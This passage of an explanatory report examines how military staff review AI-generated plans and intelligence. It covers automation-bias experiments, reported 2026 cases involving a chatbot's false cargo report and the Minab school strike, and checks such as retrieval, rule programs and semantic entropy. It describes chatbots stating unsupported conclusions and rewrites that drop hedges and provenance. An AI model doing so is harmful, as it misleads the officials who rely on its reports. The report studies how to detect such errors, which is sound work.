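The gap between 80% and 8% may be partly explained by when people saw the advice. In the aircraft task, the cadets had to commit to an answer first, whereas Shaw and Nave's volunteers could ask the chatbot before answering the puzzles. The volunteers who asked may also have been those who found the puzzles hardest. No experiment has tested both orders on military planning, but an officer could, with little effort, estimate the crossing time before reading the model's figure.

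Fluent writing may also make people less likely to question a model's output. Shaw says in an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a human expert's advice usually contains signs of doubt, which prompt the listener to question it. A model that changes "may have said" to "confirm" removes such a sign from an intelligence report. This explanation is reasonable, but Shaw and Nave didn't compare a fluent chatbot with a hesitant one, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the fluent writing.

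### When a person improves on the machine

An imperfect reviewer can still be useful if the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

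On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average covers two opposite results. People and AI together beat either one alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this.

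| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. On the hotel reviews, people overruled it in the wrong cases. The same could happen to a staff working outside its own field. The human planners in the Air Force's third DASH trial did much worse than the best tool on unfamiliar problems, so they would probably have been poor judges of its plans. An engineer who has inspected the bridge would probably judge better when to overrule the tool, as did the people who were good at identifying birds.

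Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. So the model's written justification for its course of action shouldn't be assumed to help the reviewer unless a test shows that it does.

The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance by 0.27 on tasks where they chose from fixed options and improved it by 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. A staff does both kinds of task when it drafts COAs and then picks one. Most of the AI in these experiments was older than today's chatbots, and in more than 95% of cases the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, an approach Vaccaro and colleagues consider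 promising.

If law or policy requires a person to decide, an armed force cannot use the AI alone, so the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. On average, people do better with the AI.

### Counting what gets through

Suppose a model produces 1,000 options, 10% of them faulty, and a reviewer rejects 90% of the faulty options and approves every sound one. The reviewer then approves 900 sound options and 10 faulty ones, so about 1.1% of the approved options are faulty.

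Checking takes time. Suppose a reviewer checks each option's travel times, fuel and weather, and each check takes 40 seconds. Suppose also that each faulty option has one fault, equally likely to be in any of the three, and that each check catches 90% of the faults of its kind. A reviewer with less than two minutes per option skips one or two of the checks.

| Time per option | Checks made | Faulty options that pass | Time for 1,000 options |
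|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 3 | 10 | 33 hours |
| 80 seconds | 2 | 40 | 22 hours |
| 40 seconds | 1 | 70 | 11 hours |

Cutting review time to a third lets seven times as many faults pass. Even if the brigade staff spent all sixteen planning hours on review, one officer would have less than a minute per option, enough for one check. The officer could instead review 480 options fully and discard the rest unread, and about 5 faulty options would pass. If the commander then picks three approved options at random to compare, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 3%, compared with about 20% after the hurried review of all 1,000.

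A real reviewer would probably skim all three subjects instead of skipping two, and might spot a crude mistake in seconds. The loss could therefore be smaller. But fatigue could make it larger, since nobody checks options to the same standard for 33 hours. Some of the tools in the Air Force's second trial produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and reviewing each solution for two minutes would take more than 200 hours.

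Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of faulty options and their misses are independent. Of 100 faulty options, the first reviewer passes ten, and the second passes only one of those ten on average. But if spotting the fault in five of the ten requires a patrol report that is missing from the file, neither reviewer can catch those five. The second reviewer may also work less carefully after seeing the first one's signature.

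### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Better models produce fewer faulty options, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The finding is about consistent accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about very rare errors, though rarity could have the same effect.

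A reviewer who spends two minutes on each option and catches 90% of the faulty ones will find one about every 22 minutes if 10% of options are faulty, and about every 3.7 hours if 1% are. An officer who has approved a hundred sound options in a row has learned that checking seldom changes the outcome.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose the reviewer also objects by mistake to 5% of the sound options.

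- If 10% of the 1,000 options are faulty, the reviewer raises 90 correct objections and 45 mistaken ones, so two thirds of the objections are correct.
- If 1% are faulty, there are 9 correct objections and about 50 mistaken ones, so only about 15% are correct.

In the second case, both the officer and the commander who hears the objections may reasonably start to doubt each one. By the time the model proposes something impossible, the officer who notices it has a long record of wrong objections.

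There is still good reason to prefer a more accurate model. If 1% of 1,000 options are faulty, at most 10 faulty options can pass, even if the reviewer catches none. The same number pass when 10% are faulty and the reviewer catches 90% of them. The danger is that the staff cuts review time because the model is usually right, or starts using it for decisions where a single mistake does far more harm.

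### Is human review a meaningful safeguard?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". She doubts that people who double-check an AI's work can catch every mistake. When a model draws on thousands of data points, she says, a person couldn't go through them all to check the conclusion.

Her argument is strongest for conclusions that draw on many sources. If a model reads 300 reports and concludes that the enemy will attack tonight, an officer who spends two minutes on each report needs ten hours to check the conclusion, which is too late to act on it. An officer who reads only the conclusion can judge whether it sounds plausible, but hallucinations usually sound plausible too.

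It is much weaker for a claim that has one identifiable source. An officer can compare a bridge's load limit with the engineers' report in a minute, however many documents the model read. The faults in the plan for the northern ford could be checked in the same way, since each conflicted with a few figures in the file. Catching every mistake is also a demanding standard. In the calculation above, the careful reviewer misses ten faulty options but stops ninety.

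A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits, partly to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training helps, though the cadets were looking at pictures of aircraft, a very different task from reviewing a plan as staff in wartime.

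The military case for human review depends on reviewers having enough time and on someone counting the errors they miss, and there is reason to doubt both. A former senior military official who worked on deploying AI in combat settings told Defense One that, because of the pace of deployment, there may be no steps in place to keep users sharp or to monitor how the tools affect them. The official also said that commanders tend to run out of prepared targets after about two weeks of fighting and then demand new ones quickly. Staff could then have less time to check each target just when they rely most on the tool.

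A headquarters could measure how well its review works by planting known faults in a sample of options during exercises and counting how many the reviewers find. Without such a test, a signature on a plan shows only that somebody approved it, not whether that person compared the departure time with the length of the route.

### Losing the skill to check

An officer who has never worked out a crossing time by hand will have trouble noticing a wrong one. Medicine provides some measured evidence that people can lose such skills. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies, which are camera examinations of the inside of the body, can become worse at diagnosis without it. Planning an operation uses different skills and gives people less regular practice, so the size of any loss in a headquarters is unknown.

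Most of what military writers say about whether people catch AI errors is opinion. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's command for transformation, told Defense One that people who use AI more will use their brains differently and must remain able to critique what it shows them. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warns in the same article that a model's step-by-step style may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that can help them recognise unusual cases.

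Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar argument in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, drawing on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that a commander learns through experience and practice to grasp a confused situation quickly. They argue that officers who regularly defer to software get less of that practice, and they want academies to train officers to challenge the software and to keep methods that work without it. They also write that people in high-stakes settings accept 60 to 80% of wrong recommendations. The cadets' much lower rate shows that this range doesn't hold for every task.

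Some people also claim that junior analysts trust AI tools more than senior analysts do, which would matter because juniors often write the first draft. No experiment described here compared military ranks. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were between 18 and 93 years old, and their results imply that a 30-year age difference changed how often people switched answers by less than 1.5 percentage points. Skill at the task made a bigger difference. A new analyst who is unsure how to recognise a tank in a satellite image may therefore rely more on the model, and so may a colonel who has just moved to intelligence. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers next.

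## What happened in the cases reported from the 2026 Iran war?

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and journalists have linked two American mistakes in the war to AI. In one, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and US forces were preparing to board it when officials noticed the error. In the other, US missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. A military database still listed the school as an enemy facility. Only the ship case is known to involve a false statement from a chatbot. The database error was years old and came from human record-keeping, but officials say staff relied on an AI system to catch it.

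### The report on the Chinese ship

CNN published the ship story on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays CNN's account in detail:

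1. Special Operations Command Pacific, a US headquarters in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess this intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other signals, and misidentified the cargo.
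4. The analyst used AI a second time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then went out to military officials.
5. The military moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft were already in the air.
6. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely. They discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had got the cargo wrong, and the operation did not go ahead.

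CNN did not name its sources. Four of them said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. Their agreement makes the main events credible, although a reader can't tell whether the four saw these events separately or heard about them from the same colleague. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted, since a boarding might have led to shooting, or to a diplomatic protest and an American apology.

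Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency whose story appears in NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. The coverage therefore includes no official confirmation or denial.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says nobody knows whether it was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal. GenAI.mil is a less likely candidate because it runs on an unclassified network, which should not have held secret intercepts. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, identifying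 the tool would reveal little about how often it makes mistakes, but it would show whether secret material had left government systems.

### How the story changed as others retold it

Other outlets retold CNN's story within a day or so, and some details changed. In CNN's version, repeated in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined the public and secret material. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the combined material to the chatbot. The difference affects who could have caught the mistake. An analyst who picks the documents has probably read them and can check the answer against them. If the software fetched them, the analyst may never have seen the intercept the conclusion depended on.

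The summary above The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the cargo, but CNN reported that the chatbot did. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the planned boarding as an attack that almost happened. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says all four sources described the boarding preparations and the airborne aircraft, but only two had described each.

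Human journalists presumably made most of these changes, which resemble the errors in the bad summary of the river reports. A claim from two sources was attributed to four, and a boarding was described as an attack. Readers can check the news against CNN's article, just as the officers who received the report on the ship needed to check it against the manifest.

### An invented fact or an unsupported inference?

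The published accounts quote neither the manifest nor the chatbot's answer, so it is unclear what kind of failure this was. Suppose, as a constructed example, that the manifest listed 40 vacuum pumps, which uranium enrichment plants use but so do food factories. The false report could have arisen in several ways:

- Invented fact: the chatbot writes that the manifest lists centrifuge parts, which appear in no document.
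- Unsupported inference: the chatbot reads "vacuum pumps" correctly, finds an intercept that mentions the same port and concludes that the pumps are for a weapons programme.
- Error in the sources: an intercept names the wrong ship, and the chatbot repeats the mistake accurately.

CNN's wording best fits an unsupported inference, because a chatbot that misidentifies material presumably had real material to identify. One of CNN's sources called the failure a hallucination, but that term covers both invented facts and unsupported inferences, so it doesn't show which occurred.

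The analyst could have caught an invented item in a minute by reading the manifest. Checking an inference requires knowing what the goods are for and how common they are. Suppose one in 1,000 shipments of such pumps goes to a weapons programme, and an intercept like this one is 20 times as likely for those shipments as for the rest. The chance that this shipment is one of them is then about 2%, which the US intelligence standard ICD 203 calls "almost no chance". That might justify a closer look at the ship, but a report could not honestly state that it was carrying weapons components.

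### What the second use of AI removed

The analyst saw the first answer in a chatbot's window, where it was clear that software had written it. The second use of AI put the findings into the format of an ordinary intelligence report, a format that Ynet says military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Later readers had less reason to suspect a chatbot. CNN's account does not make clear whether the report mentioned one, but officials had to discover the chatbot's role, which suggests that the report did not make it obvious.

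In the pump example, the chatbot might have answered:

> The manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps. Together with the intercept, this could point to a centrifuge plant, but the documents do not confirm it.

After reformatting, the same finding might read:

> The vessel is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Sources: signals intelligence, open sources.

The line about sources is true, since the chatbot did use both, but it doesn't say that the chatbot drew the conclusion, so a reader will assume that a trained analyst did. The reader also doesn't see the analyst's question, the warning that the documents do not confirm the claim, or the word "pumps", which an engineer might have recognised as harmless. If the analyst asked "Could this cargo be for a nuclear programme?", the chatbot may have been agreeing with a suspicion that the analyst already had.

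A reformatting step can do this without adding any false statements. Belem and colleagues found that models often drop hedges when they rewrite text, and a standard report may have no field for the prompt or the model's name. To preserve the provenance, the report would have needed the line from the manifest, a reference to the intercept and a note that a chatbot had connected them. A reviewer could then have checked the conclusion before any aircraft took off.

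One of CNN's sources said such hallucinations were not isolated in the intelligence community, but gave no number. According to The Indian Express, intelligence officials also told CNN that the rapid spread of AI puts analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source as saying "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". These remarks are plausible, but they don't show whether analysts who use chatbots make more mistakes per report than analysts who don't.

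### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which draws on a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation. A UN-backed fact-finding mission also put the death toll at more than 150. Iranian state media had earlier said that at least 168 children were killed, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

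People soon suspected that AI was to blame. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, and reports had linked Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who attributed the mistake to the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They said the compound had probably been on such a list for a long time, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

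Later reporting supports their account of where the error began. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Free Press Journal and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times, give the main dates:

- By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound.
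- In 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted structures, a football field and markings for children's activities.
- In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database.
- Until the strike in 2026, that database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although staff had reviewed the building several times.

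The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. According to The New York Times, targeting officials also used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But the commercial images from 2018 already showed the football field, so the officials' images may have been somewhat older than reported, or somebody may have failed to recognise what was in them.

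### What investigators have said about AI's part

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. CNN reported in July that the department had delayed its intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In mid-October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the openly partisan outlet Crust News, relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest. Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

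They described several preventable failures. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they claimed that some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to an error by its software. The company has an interest in denying responsibility, but people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data. They added that users can come to expect more from a system than its contract requires. Maven could therefore have worked as specified while its users relied on a check that it did not perform.

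AI's part in the strike is clearer at some stages than at others:

- Classification: no published account attributes the original military label to AI.
- Selection: Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise targets, as The Washington Post reported, but nobody has said publicly whether Maven moved this site up the list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.
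- Checking: this is where Bloomberg's officials describe overreliance.
- Language models: Claude worked inside Maven at the time, but none of these accounts attributes a statement about the school to it or to any other language model.

On this evidence, the strike involved stale information and misplaced trust in software, with no sign of a hallucination. Lyngaas reports that Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". His statement and the officials' account can both be true, because a commander can make the final decision while wrongly believing that the system has already checked the intelligence.

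The other failures make it hard to isolate AI's effect. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays that Maven did in minutes much of the target-list work that could once take staff hours. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams, which map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous options. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. A larger staff with more time might have caught the mistake even if it trusted Maven just as much.

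It's also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

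Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many false alarms they had raised or how many errors they had missed. The functions also need access to the relevant records, so they cannot compare the analyst's 2019 note with the database if the note is still in an unconnected tool.

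The UN-backed mission instead considered whether the strike was lawful. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### Where each error could have stopped

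| | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error began | A chatbot's answer about the cargo | A database entry that nobody had updated |
| Kind of failure | Invented fact or unsupported inference, as far as is known | Stale information |
| How it gained authority | AI gave it the format of a standard intelligence report | The official target database contained it, and some staff expected Maven to flag problems |
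| Who could have caught it | The analyst, by reading the manifest; the recipients, by asking how the analyst had identified the cargo | Database staff, by recording the change seen in 2019; target reviewers, by using a recent image; a civilian-harm team |
| Outcome | Officials found the error shortly before the boarding | The missiles hit the school |

The two claims needed different checks. The claim about the ship was new, so a reviewer had to trace it back to the manifest. The claim about the school had a long official history, and tracing it back would have led to a genuine military compound. The reviewer needed to look for newer information that contradicted the entry. A rule requiring AI-generated text to be marked would have helped with the ship but not with the school, because the school's entry did not come from a chatbot.

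The accounts do not explain why officials took a second look at the ship report. One likely reason is that boarding a Chinese vessel is rare and obviously dangerous, so the report received individual attention. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets. Checking each one afresh for ten minutes would have taken about 170 hours of work, so the staff would have needed many reviewers or an earlier start.

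Two cases cannot show how often such errors happen. The public knows about the ship because people talked to CNN, and about the school because so many children died. A false report that led to no operation, or a strike on an empty building that was wrongly listed, is much less likely to make the news.

Military systems displayed information without its source long before chatbots existed. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system, where nothing marked it as a test. Staff resolved the alarm by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. The check worked because the sensors did not depend on the computer that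 had displayed the attack. The equivalent check was the manifest for the ship and a recent satellite image for the school.

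## Which technical checks reduce the errors, and by how much?

An officer can check one claim against a ship's manifest in a minute, but few staffs have time to check every claim in every summary. Software can do part of this work by fetching source documents, testing a plan against fixed rules, comparing several answers to one question, withholding doubtful answers or passing the output to a second model. Most measurements of these checks come from civilian tests on law, trivia and science. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview for doctors, sets the goal of using several layers of checks to reduce the risk of hallucinations, not eliminate it.

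### Retrieval with citations

In retrieval grounding, search software first picks documents that seem relevant to the question. It often does this by turning the question and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and choosing the closest matches. The model then answers from these documents, usually with citations.

Vendors of legal research tools claimed in 2023 and 2024 that this method had largely solved the problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three such tools with 202 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal,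 or if it was correct but gave no sources for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with about 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

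GPT-4 without retrieval did worse than all three, so retrieval probably helped. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess.

Some of the errors began with the search. When asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by another judge in which one party was named William Luther. Other errors came from misreading a relevant document. Westlaw's tool presented a company's promise as the court's position because the judgment described the promise. A model could make the same mistake with an intercept in which an enemy officer boasts about his unit's strength.

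Lexis+ AI also described a rule on searching cars as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Magesh and colleagues say such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because the link works and the reader has to study the source to find the problem. Retrieval would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab if the search had returned only the official database entry, which was genuine but years out of date.

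Legal research is harder than looking up a load limit because courts disagree and later decisions replace earlier ones. That makes it a better comparison for intelligence, where reports also conflict and go out of date. The legal tools are from 2024, and newer models probably read their sources more accurately. But the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC still found sourcing problems in 2025 when they tested AI assistants on news questions.

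### Rules and simulators

Citations don't help much when the times and places in a plan are each correct but don't fit together. A program can test such a plan if the model writes it in fixed fields, such as unit, departure time and route. Goecks and Waytowich had COA-GPT write its orders in JSON, a common format for structured data, with an identification number and map coordinates in each command. A simple program could compare these commands with the permitted list and the table of units. It would have caught both mistakes in the sample plan in COA-GPT's prompt.

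The plan for the northern ford would fail three such rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Departure time plus travel time is no later than the start of the crossing | 02:00 + 60 km ÷ 20 km/h = 05:00, and the crossing starts at 04:00 | Reject |
| The flight there and back, plus the time overhead, is within the helicopters' range | 360 km + 1 hour × 200 km/h = 560 km, and the range is 400 km | Reject |
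| The drone's camera is below the cloud | The drone is at 3,000 m, and the cloud starts at 800 m | Reject |

The program gives the same verdict every time, and it can test thousands of plans in the time an officer takes to read one. But the numbers must come from the staff's own tables. If the model fills in the column's speed itself and writes 30 km/h, the program calculates that the tanks arrive at 04:00 and passes the plan, even if the real column is slower. Somebody also has to keep the tables in a form the program can read, as the developers of the best tool in DASH-3 did before the trial.

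A simulator can test what happens when things go wrong. Suppose the battalion leaves at 01:00 and finishes crossing ten minutes before sunrise, so the plan now passes the timing rule. If each of the 120 vehicles has a 0.2% chance of breaking down in the ford, and every breakdown blocks the ford for more than ten minutes, about 21% of simulated crossings (1 − 0.998¹²⁰) finish late. The commander can then decide whether to accept that risk.

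How well the simulation tests a plan depends on how accurately it models the battle. A plan could score well in the COA-GPT experiment by exploiting an enemy that stayed in fixed positions, but fail against a commander who moved the reserve.

The rules don't test whether a plan serves the commander's intent. If the commander wants the southern bridge kept intact for the brigade behind, a plan that blows it up to stop a counterattack would still pass all three rules. The staff could add a rule about the bridge, but only if somebody had thought to write down that the commander wants it kept. The program also doesn't detect false premises. If the engineers surveyed the ford in a dry month and it has rained for a week, the water may be too deep for any vehicle, but the program will still calculate a two-hour crossing. A crude rule can also reject a sound plan. For example, the cloud rule would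 exclude a drone with radar, which works through cloud.

Little evidence shows how many bad plans such checks remove in practice. In DASH-2, one change to an algorithm would have fixed most of one tool's invalid recommendations, but the Air Force did not say whether that change meant adding a missing rule. How much a rule helps depends on how often the model makes the mistake it catches, so a staff could start by recording why its officers reject plans and writing rules for the most common reasons.

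### Agreement between samples

A staff can also ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure for this. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could produce a different one. The method works as follows:

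1. The model answers the same question several times, ten in their main tests, at a temperature of 1.
2. A language model compares the answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, however different their wording.
3. Software calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

The simplest version uses only the number of answers in each group:

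semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is a group's share of the answers and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose an officer asks ten times where the enemy reserve is. Six answers place it in the wood, three in the village and one at the railway station.

| Group | Share p | −p × ln(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Village | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Railway station | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1 | 0.90 |

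The result is about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give about 2.30. The officer can tell from a score of 0.90 that the model's answer is unstable, but not whether the wood is correct.

The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well, so the method can be used with a chatbot that returns only text.

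AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Across six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treated every rewording as a different answer and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

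Grouping can go wrong when answers differ only in precision. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, and the software treated this as disagreement. It might do the same with "east of the river" and "12 km east of the river".

Summaries take more work to check, because two summaries of one file may cover different points without contradicting each other. For short biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. With two questions per claim, checking a summary of forty claims this way would require 240 extra answers, plus the comparisons between them.

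Later results are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 on questions, 0.51 to 0.61 on answers from retrieved documents, and 0.52 to 0.56 on summaries, which is hardly better than guessing (0.5).

Li and colleagues took five samples, where Farquhar and colleagues took ten, and had GPT-4o mini label the answers, which may have added mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the documents that went with their questions because models given the documents made too few errors to study. The test by Li and colleagues is therefore closer to conditions in a headquarters, where the model usually has documents to work from.

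Agreement between samples is still useful if software measures it differently. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer. One version scored 0.61 to 0.71 on answers from retrieved documents and 0.59 to 0.70 on summaries. All four models tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so these figures may not apply to the much larger models behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

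### Errors that repeat

Comparing samples can't expose a mistake that appears in all of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 16 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning and inconsistent otherwise. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

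Part of this result follows from the definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is close to zero, so a self-consistent error can't look more uncertain than a right answer. More importantly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeated questioning misses. The models tested date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the leading models of 2026.

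In a long answer, one false claim can also lead to others. Once a model has written that the 4th Tank Battalion is at the ford, a sentence about the battalion's strength follows naturally, even if the battalion isn't there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run, so a check that relies on it is more likely to miss them. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. If the software flags one claim in a summary, the officer should therefore check the next few too, even if they aren't flagged.

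On one of the paper's tests, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest. The abstract's statement that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading. The main thing that worsened with size was the relative rise in false claims between the start and the end of an answer.

### Abstention and stated confidence

The staff can use an uncertainty score as a safeguard by setting a threshold. If a claim's score is above the threshold, the software withholds the claim or sends it to a person. The software will also withhold some true claims.

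The table gives estimates for 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The threshold flags 180 of the 900 true claims, or 20%. The estimates assume that the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not.

| AUROC of the score | False claims flagged | All claims flagged | Share of the remaining claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 20 | 200 | 10.0% |
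| 0.60 | 31 | 211 | 8.7% |
| 0.79 | 62 | 242 | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 83 | 263 | 2.3% |

At a score of 0.79, the average in the 2024 study, the staff has to look up about a quarter of the claims, and the check halves the error rate among the rest. At 0.60, typical of the newer results, the staff has to look up nearly as many claims for very little reduction in errors.

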